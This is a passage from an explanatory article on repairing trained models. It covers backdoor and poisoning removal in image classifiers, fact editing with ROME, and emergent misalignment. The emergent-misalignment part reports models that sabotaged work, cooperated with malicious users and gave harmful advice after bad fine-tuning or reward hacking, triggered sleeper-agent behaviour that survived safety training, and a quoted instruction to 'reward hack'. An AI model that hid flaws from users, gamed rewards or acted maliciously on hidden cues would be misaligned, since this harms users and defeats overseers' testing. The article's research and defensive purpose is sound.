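| No repair | 18.2% | 18.2% | none |
| Retraining without the identified images | 40.7% | 19.5% | +0.04 points |
| SSD | 83.4% | 18.2% | −5.7 points |
| Potion | 93.7% | 68.0% | −1.4 points |

Potion was also faster, taking about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 141 for retraining. Its success depends on the type of poison. In further tests on a larger kind of image model, with photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, it reached 98% against a patch that appeared in a different corner each time and 81% against a faint wave pattern laid over the whole picture. When the researchers identified only one bad image, the figure for the wave pattern dropped to 24%, and Potion brought no improvement against the moving patch.

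Schoepf and colleagues did not test Potion on swapped labels. They argue that a model has to memorise each mislabelled image separately, so there is no shared pattern to remove. This is plausible for labels swapped at random. But a supplier who mistakes one mushroom species for another mislabels mushrooms that look alike, and a model can learn a general rule from those errors.

### Tracing back from a failure

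All of these methods start from bad training examples that somebody has already found. The mushroom keeper starts with a sick customer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, work from this end, using influence functions, which estimate how much a training example contributed to a particular answer. Slightly simplified, the formula is

influence of z on the failure = −(slope at the failure)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (slope at z)

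where z is one training example. The terms are easiest to understand from right to left:

- The slope at z lists how fast the model's error on z would change if each weight changed.
- H, called the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the overall training error change as the weights move. Its inverse, together with the minus sign, converts the slope at z into an estimate of how the trained weights would shift if z counted slightly more in training.
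- The slope at the failure converts that shift into a change in the error on the failing case. The error here is measured against the answer that the model actually gave, even though that answer was wrong.

In a model with one weight, all three terms are ordinary numbers. If the slope at the failure is 3, H is 4 and the slope at z is 2, the influence is −(3 × 2)/4 = −1.5. Giving z more importance would bring the model closer to its wrong answer, so z is a suspect. Li and colleagues describe their results with the sign reversed, so suspects have high scores.

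The formula estimates what would have happened without a given training example, which is the question used to define a root cause. Retraining the model without each example in turn would be more accurate, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this would take 50,000 runs.

For large networks the approximation is often poor. Li and colleagues used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, for which H would have more than 100 trillion entries, so practical methods have to estimate it. The formula also considers one training example at a time, whereas bad examples often have a combined effect. If a network learns the same rule from 500 patched images, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, as with the mushroom keeper's two bad suppliers.

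Li and colleagues tested EK-FAC, a leading version of the method, on CIFAR-10 after a BadNet attack that used a black patch. It found 67% of the 500 bad images, but only 2.8% of the images it flagged were bad. This means it flagged about 12,000 images, nearly a quarter of the training set.

Delta-Influence measures how the scores change when the failing image is altered. The researchers give the image a random label and distort it, for example by blurring or rotating it. This breaks the connection between the hidden pattern and the wrong label, so the scores of the bad training examples fall, while those of clean examples show no clear trend. A clean example's score may still fall once by chance, so the researchers repeat the comparison with several distortions and flag an example only if its score drops sharply in nearly all of them. The procedure requires only one failing image and no knowledge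 of the attack.

The researchers tried it against the black patch, a faint pattern covering the whole image, and Witches' Brew, an attack that imperceptibly changes images but keeps their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, each attack altered 500 images.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Bad images found by EK-FAC | Share of its flagged images that were bad | Bad images found by Delta-Influence | Share of its flagged images that were bad |
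|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Faint pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |

Retraining without the images that Delta-Influence had flagged brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100). Using EK-FAC to flag the images achieved this in only three.

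The result for Witches' Brew is surprising because the repair worked even though Delta-Influence missed four fifths of the bad images. When Li and colleagues instead removed the 80.6% of bad images that the method had not flagged, the attack still succeeded every time. Removing the flagged images reduced its success to zero. The flagged set also contained nearly 3,000 clean images, so the comparison doesn't prove that the 97 or so bad images in it were solely responsible. But it does show that finding a large fraction of the bad data can be useless if that fraction leaves out the examples that matter. Goel and colleagues could not have seen this in their experiments, because they always chose the identified bad examples at random.

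A failing case was also a better starting point than a bad training example. When Li and colleagues traced Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 from one of the altered training images, they found only 8.4% of the bad images, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100, both starting points worked. Starting from several failures helps too. In a test with a black patch on larger photographs, 49% of the flagged images were bad when the search began from one failing image, and 67% when it began from five. Starting from ten brought almost no further gain.

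The false alarms affect the choice of repair. Li and colleagues recommend retraining or fine-tuning on the remaining data, since both still worked well without many of the clean images. SSD removed the poison but reduced accuracy, because it also weakened weights that mattered for the clean images flagged by mistake. Goel and colleagues had found SSD better than retraining against their white patch, but they gave it only truly bad examples. A developer who has missed many bad examples may therefore do better with SSD or Potion, while one who has flagged too many clean examples should probably retrain.

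All of these experiments used image classifiers, and most of the attacks add a hidden pattern. Li and colleagues also chose their detection thresholds by trying different values on validation data. Someone maintaining a system who had a single complaint and no confirmed bad examples would have less information to work with.

### Rollback and gradient ascent on a power grid

Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (September 2026) compared rollback with several kinds of unlearning for the controllers of a simulated power grid in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*. One small neural network managed ten electric-car charging stations, and another managed solar panels. Training was planned to last 3,000 rounds. In rounds 900 to 949, a simulated attacker replaced the correct outputs in the training data with destructive ones. The charging network learned to draw the maximum 500 kilowatts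 at all times, when about 27 would have been normal. The researchers put the networks into service immediately after the attack.

Gradient ascent reverses training by changing the weights to increase the model's error on the bad examples. The developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data. The researchers found that the plain version made the charging network forget the attacker's outputs but didn't make it safe. It still drew about 115 kilowatts, and its outputs for power, voltage and current often contradicted one another. Scrub had a similar difficulty with many classes, since moving away from a wrong answer doesn't determine which other answer to move toward. The researchers' own version adds a penalty, during both steps, for outputs that break physical rules, such as the rule that power must equal voltage times current.

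| Method | What the keeper needs | Must she know when the corruption began? | Outputs that break a physical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing | No | 34.2% |
| Plain gradient ascent | The bad examples and clean data | No, if logs preserve the bad examples | 18.7% |
| Gradient ascent with physical rules | The same, and the rules | No, if logs preserve the bad examples | 1.4% |
| Rollback and replay | An earlier checkpoint and clean data | Yes | 2.8% |
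| SISA with four shards | Shards set up before training, and clean data | She must know which shard to roll back and how far | 3.9% |
| Full retraining | Clean data | No | 0.9% |

A network that had never been attacked broke a rule in 0.8% of cases. Every repair in the table uses clean training data, so the study tests the favourable case, in which no undiscovered bad examples remain.

The paper's method appears slightly better than rollback, but it also received far more clean training. It fine-tuned for 1,500 rounds, while rollback replayed only the 50 rounds of the attack. Plain gradient ascent was at a disadvantage too, because its fine-tuning left out the physical rules used in the original training. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that after plain gradient ascent the grid's voltage was outside the safe range 26% of the time in one comparison and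 100% in another.

Rollback repaired the charging network in 2 seconds, compared with 38 for Haider and colleagues' method and 39 for SISA. But it was this fast only because the attack was found at once. At the same speed, rollback would take as long as their method if the attack had begun about 950 rounds earlier. If the operators had noticed the attack only at the end of the planned training, they would have had to replay 2,100 of the 3,000 rounds. Haider and colleagues point out that operators often discover such attacks weeks or months later. By then they may have deleted the clean checkpoint, or the attacker may have corrupted it.

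Gradient ascent needs no checkpoint, but it does need the bad examples. Haider and colleagues expect operators to find them in audit logs. If the logs are incomplete, they suggest reconstructing the examples from the attacker's method and the dates of the attack. Operators would then again have to know when the corruption began. Haider and colleagues state that the method works nearly as well with reconstructed examples, but they report no results from that test.

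## Editing a single fact in a language model

Model editing corrects a fact in place without using the training data, which all the repairs described so far use in some way. If a language model has one fact wrong and its maintainer knows the right answer, they can change a small part of the weights so that the model gives that answer.

The standard example edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome instead of Paris. This replaces a true fact with a false one, which is the reverse of a repair, but the procedure is the same. Researchers test with false facts because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so if it gives the new answer, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

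### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The result for each token is a list of numbers called its hidden state.

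Their search method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

1. In the first run, the researchers record every hidden state and the probability of the answer "Paris".
2. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely.
3. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one hidden state to its recorded value. If "Paris" becomes much more likely again, that state carries information about the answer.

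Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, already knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state recovered up to 8.7 percentage points on average, with the largest effect in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name (here "Tower"). At that token, restoring the output of the feed-forward networks in ten neighbouring layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

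### Giving one key a new value

Each feed-forward network ends with a matrix W, a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers, k, into another, Wk. ROME treats W as a store in which the key k identifies a subject and the value Wk encodes the model's information about that subject. ROME edits a fact in three steps.

The editor first finds the key for the Eiffel Tower, k₁, by running the model on several short texts that end with the tower's name and averaging the results. She then searches for a new value, v₁, that makes the model continue the prompt with "Rome". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, she changes W so that k₁ produces v₁, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. This last step has an exact solution:

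new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

The difference v₁ − Wk₁ is the new value minus the old one. C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text and how often. If the columns of a matrix K are those keys, C is KKᵀ. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which gives a "rank one" matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row.

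Multiplying the added term by any other key k shows what the edit does to that key:

change in the output for k = (v₁ − Wk₁) × (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The fraction is 1 for k₁ itself, so its output changes by the full amount. For every other key, the fraction depends on how much that key overlaps with k₁.

### A store with three subjects

An invented store with only two numbers in each key and value shows the overlap. In each value, the first number is the model's support for Paris and the second is its support for Rome. Let C be the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged and so drops out of the formula. The edit changes the Eiffel Tower's value from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by adding (−1, 1).

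| Subject | Key | Value before | Share of the change | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Mona Lisa | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0.4, 0.6) |

After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model also places the Louvre in Rome, even though the edit didn't mention the Louvre. This happens because the Louvre's key, the internal vector the model uses to look up facts about it, overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's. The model still places the Mona Lisa, which hangs in the Louvre, in Paris.

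C is the identity if the sample text mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Mona Lisa once each and never mentions the Louvre. If the text also mentions the Louvre nine times, the formula protects the Louvre, whose share of the change falls from 0.6 to about 0.09. But the Mona Lisa's share goes from 0 to about −0.64, which pushes it further towards Paris. That does no harm here, but it shows that protecting common subjects can move the side effects to rarer ones. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to keep subjects apart. Even so, *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that correlations of this kind inside the model are the main source of unwanted side effects.

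Meng and colleagues tested for such side effects on neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer is also true. For the Eiffel Tower, these might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one practically every time, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompt. A single edit did little harm to neighbouring subjects on average. The model preferred the right answer for them in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact reduced that figure to 40.4%.

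### Consequences that don't follow the edit

A language model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces a test for them, RippleEdits. Some of its questions cover facts that should change with the edit, and others cover facts that should stay the same, such as the tower's height. The scores include only edits that succeeded and questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, the editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% across the models tested.

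After being edited with ROME, GPT-2 correctly answered 26.5% of questions about logical implications of the edit. For example, a model that learns Prince has a new brother should also know that Prince is that man's brother. On questions that combine the edited fact with another fact, accuracy was about 38%. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance generally falls further as questions require more reasoning steps. Only questions that used another name for the subject caused little trouble, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting.

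The score for facts that should have stayed the same was also low, at 37.6%. In these tests, the edited model had lost most of what it could previously say about the subject. In the key-value picture, this may be because questions about the tower's city, height and architect all use nearly the same key, so a new value can affect all of them. ROME's penalty protects only the model's general idea of what the subject is, and not always successfully. After Meng and colleagues changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the edited model described the game in one sample as "a standard for Microsoft Office".

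Someone who checks only whether the old error is gone could miss this damage. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that the model LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits. It gave the old answer to only 20.5% of them. It avoided answering 45%, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text for the rest.

After an edit, models were less often right about its implications when the subject was well known and so had more facts connected to it. In another model, GPT-J, edits made with ROME gave correct logical implications in 53.8% of cases for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The Eiffel Tower is therefore probably a harder case than a village church. Accuracy on ripple effects was higher in larger models, but the largest model the researchers edited with ROME had 20 billion weights, so the results may be too pessimistic for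 current models.

A much simpler method left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, it scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. The model could evidently work out many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, and ROME's change to the weights did not give it the same ability. But such a statement affects only the prompts that include it, as with OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins.

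### Realistic tests and long sequences of edits

Even the edited fact is less secure than the early scores suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Such methods succeed about 96% of the time in the usual laboratory tests, but their average success rate was 38.5% when the researchers judged complete answers to ordinary questions. A corrected version of ROME was among the better methods, at 58.5%.

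The laboratory tests gave the model part of the answer. If an edit teaches the model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, the usual test supplies "Horacio" and asks for the next word, even if the model produced a different first name. The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model adds afterwards. Edited models often went on to repeat themselves or contradict what they had just written. In an experiment on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, ROME's success rate was 95% when the researchers cut off the answers and 48% when they let the model finish.

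Those results are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. In the realistic test, average success fell to about 10%, and ROME's fell to 0.1%. ROME also destroyed nearly all of the unrelated knowledge the researchers checked.

The three-subject store shows how one edit can partly undo another. Suppose the editor notices that the Louvre's value has changed and edits it back to (1, 0), with C still the identity. The Eiffel Tower receives 0.6 of that change, so its value goes from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64), which is still closer to Rome than to Paris, but by less than before. If she keeps re-editing the two in turn, both will converge to the values she wants. If she instead edits 1,000 overlapping facts only once each, they won't converge in this way.

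Yang and colleagues saw this loss with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once. They edited 100 facts in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially, but its success rate fell sharply as they added more, and the later edits were less effective too. MEMIT did best when they made all the edits together, so a keeper who uses it would do better to collect her corrections than to make them one by one. But no method the researchers tried in batches reached 30% success on 1,000 edits.

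Later methods try to keep edits away from the main weights. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stores them in side copies of one layer's matrix and uses a copy only when a prompt activates it strongly enough. It groups similar edits and monitors which ones fail. When too many have failed, it deletes the worst copy and trains a new one on the failed edits, which is a restart on a very small scale. It also merges the copies from time to time.

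The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. GRACE and WISE are earlier methods that also store edits separately, and MEMIT-mass is a variant of MEMIT.

| Method | New answer given after 1 edit | New answers given after 1,000 edits | The same, with reworded questions | Unrelated answers unchanged after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
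| MEMIT-mass | 84% | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| GRACE | 97% | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 94% | 45% | 44% | 51% |
| REPAIR | 94% | 68% | 65% | 89% |

REPAIR has the best balance, since GRACE retains almost every edit but rarely applies it to a reworded question. But about a third of REPAIR's edits had failed by the end. The editing also did some wider damage, lowering the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 65.9% to 63.3% after only 100 edits.

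These scores may also overstate how well the methods work in ordinary use. WISE gave the new answer for 45% of the 1,000 edits in this test, but for only 7% in Yang and colleagues' realistic test of the same model. The two tests used different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but REPAIR's 68% might fall similarly in a realistic test.

### The gap between locating and editing

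ROME's design rests on the assumption that the best place to correct a fact is where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues' averaged results supported this, since edits generalised best in the middle layers that causal tracing had pointed to. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption one fact at a time.

Researchers used tracing to estimate where GPT-J stores 652 facts. Many appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits to those layers still worked. Edits at layer 6 were not more successful for facts that tracing located there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

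ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods and other measures of success, including the effect on reworded prompts and on neighbouring subjects. They also tried erasing a fact, a task where knowing the fact's location ought to help, but knowing it made almost no difference. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

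Their tentative explanation is that a model builds up information over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, many layers could store a given fact, and tracing finds the ones that happen to store it.

Engineers often treat a successful repair as confirmation that they have found the fault. As with loss spikes, that inference can fail, because an edit can succeed in a layer that had little to do with the original error. Causal tracing shows where the model carries the information while it answers, but it doesn't identify the training data that caused the error. Anyone who wants the root cause still has to search the data.

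The result is fairly good news for someone who only wants to repair the model, because she can skip the search for the right location. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, uses the editing software's default layer instead of searching for one.

### Which errors are narrow enough

The case for editing is mostly practical. Each ROME edit to GPT-2 XL took Meng and colleagues about two seconds on one graphics processor. ROME needs a sample of ordinary text to estimate C, but not the data that caused the error. Every other change to the weights described so far would take far more computing time to correct a wrong fact in a model that took months to train.

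An edit is easy to reverse if the person who made it saves the matrix she added to the model's weights, because she can then subtract it. Even without that record, an edit can leave evidence. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal which layer was changed. This could help people who suspect that someone else has tampered with their model.

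Editing is best suited to isolated facts about a single subject, such as the birth year of a minor novelist, because the keeper knows the right answer and few other facts depend on it. She can list those dependent facts and test the edited model on them in several wordings, letting it give complete answers. She should also check other facts about the novelist, which ROME is most likely to damage. If she has hundreds of such errors to fix, the edits will begin to interfere with one another, and even REPAIR loses about a third of its edits by the time it has made 1,000.

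Correcting a real error may be somewhat easier than these experiments suggest. A model that wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still associate it with the Seine and with France, so the correction would agree with much of what it has learned. Most of the experiments tried to insert a falsehood that contradicted what the model had learned. But if the error is old and the model has learned other things from it, this advantage disappears. The editor then has to find and correct each consequence, because the weights contain no record of what depended on the original error.

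The mushroom learner's ring rule is too broad to correct by editing a single fact. The keeper could change what the learner recalls about death caps, but the learner would still apply the rule to the next poisonous mushroom with a ring on its stem. A habit such as flattery is even less suitable for this kind of edit, because it affects a model's general behaviour and has no single subject whose key an editor could look up.

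## Emergent misalignment: repairing an error that has spread

Fact editing suits an error about one subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a narrow set of bad examples can change how a language model behaves on almost any subject, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw that the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

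*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares four authors with the original, found that about 20% of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned. The share rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model can still refuse a directly harmful request while giving harmful answers to harmless questions, so it has not simply become obedient to bad requests.

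Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure code and stayed well behaved. The other learned from the same flawed code as the misaligned model, but in its training data the user asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on secure coding. This model also seemed to behave normally, so the flaws alone could not explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the misalignment depended on the intention the answers implied. Giving a teacher the flawed code she asked for is helpful, while hiding a flaw from a user suggests malice.

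*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. A developer who has saved checkpoints may therefore be able to roll back to one that has the new skill without the misalignment.

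### A general character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared models before and after the training to find out what the bad examples change. They first reproduced the effect with bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

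The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's hidden states down into features. Theirs had about 2.1 million features, of which only a few are active at any time. They measured how active each feature was while the model answered 44 test questions, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. To see which of these affected behaviour, they changed the hidden states directly:

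new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction of the feature

The direction is a list of numbers that represents the feature. A positive strength turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. The researchers chose the ten features with the strongest effect. Turning up one of these features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

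The most powerful of the ten features is called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and increasing its activity made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm and had different effects from the toxic persona feature, which led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. One of the sarcasm features produced factual errors.

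Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the many characters a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character helps the model reproduce the bad examples, because it makes undisclosed flaws more likely. But that character also has views on money, medicine and politics, which then affect the model's answers on those subjects.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the speaker being a careful assistant rather than a malicious one. The careful assistant hides a flaw in 1% of its code, and the malicious one in 50%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two flawed answers the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favor of malice. If the user asks for flawed code for a course, both assistants would supply it, so the odds don't change.

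Later work supports parts of this account. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that misalignment in the Qwen2.5 models was associated with a stronger persona, not with a general drift back towards the less aligned base model, after measuring the two changes separately. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that bad examples merely wear away a model's earlier safety training.

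A general character is much harder to edit out of a model than a single wrong fact. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three kinds of weight edit after training left the misaligned disposition in place. Suppressing the persona while the model was running reduced that disposition by only about a third.

### Repair with a few good examples

Further training works much better than these edits, at least by the usual measure. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 flawed programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, due to a single ambiguous answer. (The paper puts this at 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140.) The good examples didn't have to be about code. After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% of answers were misaligned.

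The speed is surprising under the invented calculation, which adds up evidence in a way that fine-tuning doesn't. If the malicious character writes sound code half the time, each sound answer only about halves the odds of malice, and outweighing 6,000 flawed answers would take more than 30,000 sound ones. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights according to how badly the model predicts the next example, so once the model has learned to write flawed code, further flawed examples change little.

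*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically whether the good examples used for repair have to cover the same subject as the bad ones. Its 12 sets of good and bad examples combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread most strongly to questions that involved the same task as the bad examples, but good examples from most of the 12 sets brought it close to zero, whichever bad examples had caused it.

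Not all harmless training has this effect. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that practice in one unrelated skill repaired models only if the bad training had damaged that skill. The practice did not repair a model that had become better at the skill after training on bad medical advice.

How complete a repair looks also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues used the same 44 questions as before, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) used 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and scored only the worst of ten answers to each. The second test is much stricter. If 5% of a model's answers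 are harmful, the chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers and then on the correct ones. Training on the correct answers lowered average harmfulness from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.07 before either round of training. The full-size model recovered best, from 0.80 to 0.18. After the repair, the two smaller models described themselves as much less harmful and stated better intentions, but their answers remained more harmful than those descriptions suggested. As with Claude Mythos 5, the models' descriptions of themselves were not enough to establish how they would behave.

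Wang and colleagues also saw signs that the repair was incomplete. In a broader test, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that unrelated good examples mainly stop the bad lesson from spreading, while good examples on the original subject do more to reverse it.

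### Repairs that hold only in some contexts

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment can survive a repair without showing up in ordinary evaluations. They trained GPT-4o on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But with a system prompt requiring answers formatted as Python strings, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

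That is still only about one answer in 250, so the repair removed nearly all the misbehaviour the researchers could measure. The gap was much larger when they mixed good examples with bad ones from the start, as usually happens when bad data enters a large training set by accident. The table compares ordinary prompts with prompts that contained cues from the training data.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with cues |
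|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flawed code followed by 10,000 good examples | about 0.04% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code mixed with good examples | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% flawed code mixed with good examples | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code that users had asked for | near zero | 7.1% |

The last row revises the finding from Betley and colleagues' most important control. GPT-4.1 was misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, although GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. The implied intention still matters, because the request removed the misalignment from ordinary conversations, but the request didn't make the training harmless.

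In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave normal answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The researchers' explanation is that a model can fit bad examples either by changing its behaviour everywhere or by learning to behave badly when certain cues are present. Good examples without those cues correct the general change but do little to remove the conditional one. A keeper can therefore make a model pass ordinary tests without knowing what went wrong, but to check the repair properly she needs to know which cues to include. If she has never found the fish recipes, for example, she is unlikely to test the model with questions about fishing trips.

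In its 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic studied this problem in a more realistic setting by letting models learn to cheat in coding environments that it used for real training. The models went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, much as the later model trained on 80 flawed environments attacked simulated systems. Dubiński and colleagues report that ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

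The narrow range of safety examples seems to be part of the reason. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists the three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: diversifying the safety training, preventing the cheating, and changing the instructions that accompanied it.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) had already shown that conditional behaviour could survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave maliciously when they saw a trigger, and the behaviour persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. In the newer experiments, the triggers were unintended.

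### Changing the instructions during training

The last of Anthropic's remedies, inoculation prompting, follows from the control experiment with the class. If a model is likely to cheat during training, developers tell it that cheating is acceptable there, so that cheating doesn't imply malice. They leave the instruction out when they use the model. One version in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reads "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and includes the explanation that this will help the developers understand their environments.

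Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% and that it had started using the method to train Claude. The model still learns to cheat, but this causes less misalignment in its other behavior.

The instruction can also become a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When the same instruction was present after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had generated the false answers itself, as it would in reinforcement learning. In a different model, including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data also reduced misalignment. Anthropic's setup was closer to these last two conditions, which may explain part of its better result.

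In a further experiment, instructions that resembled the original also brought back the unwanted behaviour, as did some with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were stronger triggers when they produced hidden states closer to those of the original instruction. Similarity in hidden states predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity in wording did. A developer could use this measure to choose which prompts to test, provided she knows the original instruction.

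Anthropic's result may also not transfer well to other models. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce the study with open models. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the instruction asking the model to cheat gave the highest average misalignment, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. The reader also noted that most rates were low and the margins of error wide, so this is weak evidence against the method.

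### Whether repaired models relapse

A continual learner keeps receiving data after a repair, and some of it may be bad again. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this case. They trained models on misaligned answers for different lengths of time, then on good answers until each model's misalignment was close to its original level, and then on bad examples again. The models became misaligned within a few steps. Those with the longest first exposure relapsed fastest, even though all the models had shown about the same misalignment just before the last stage.

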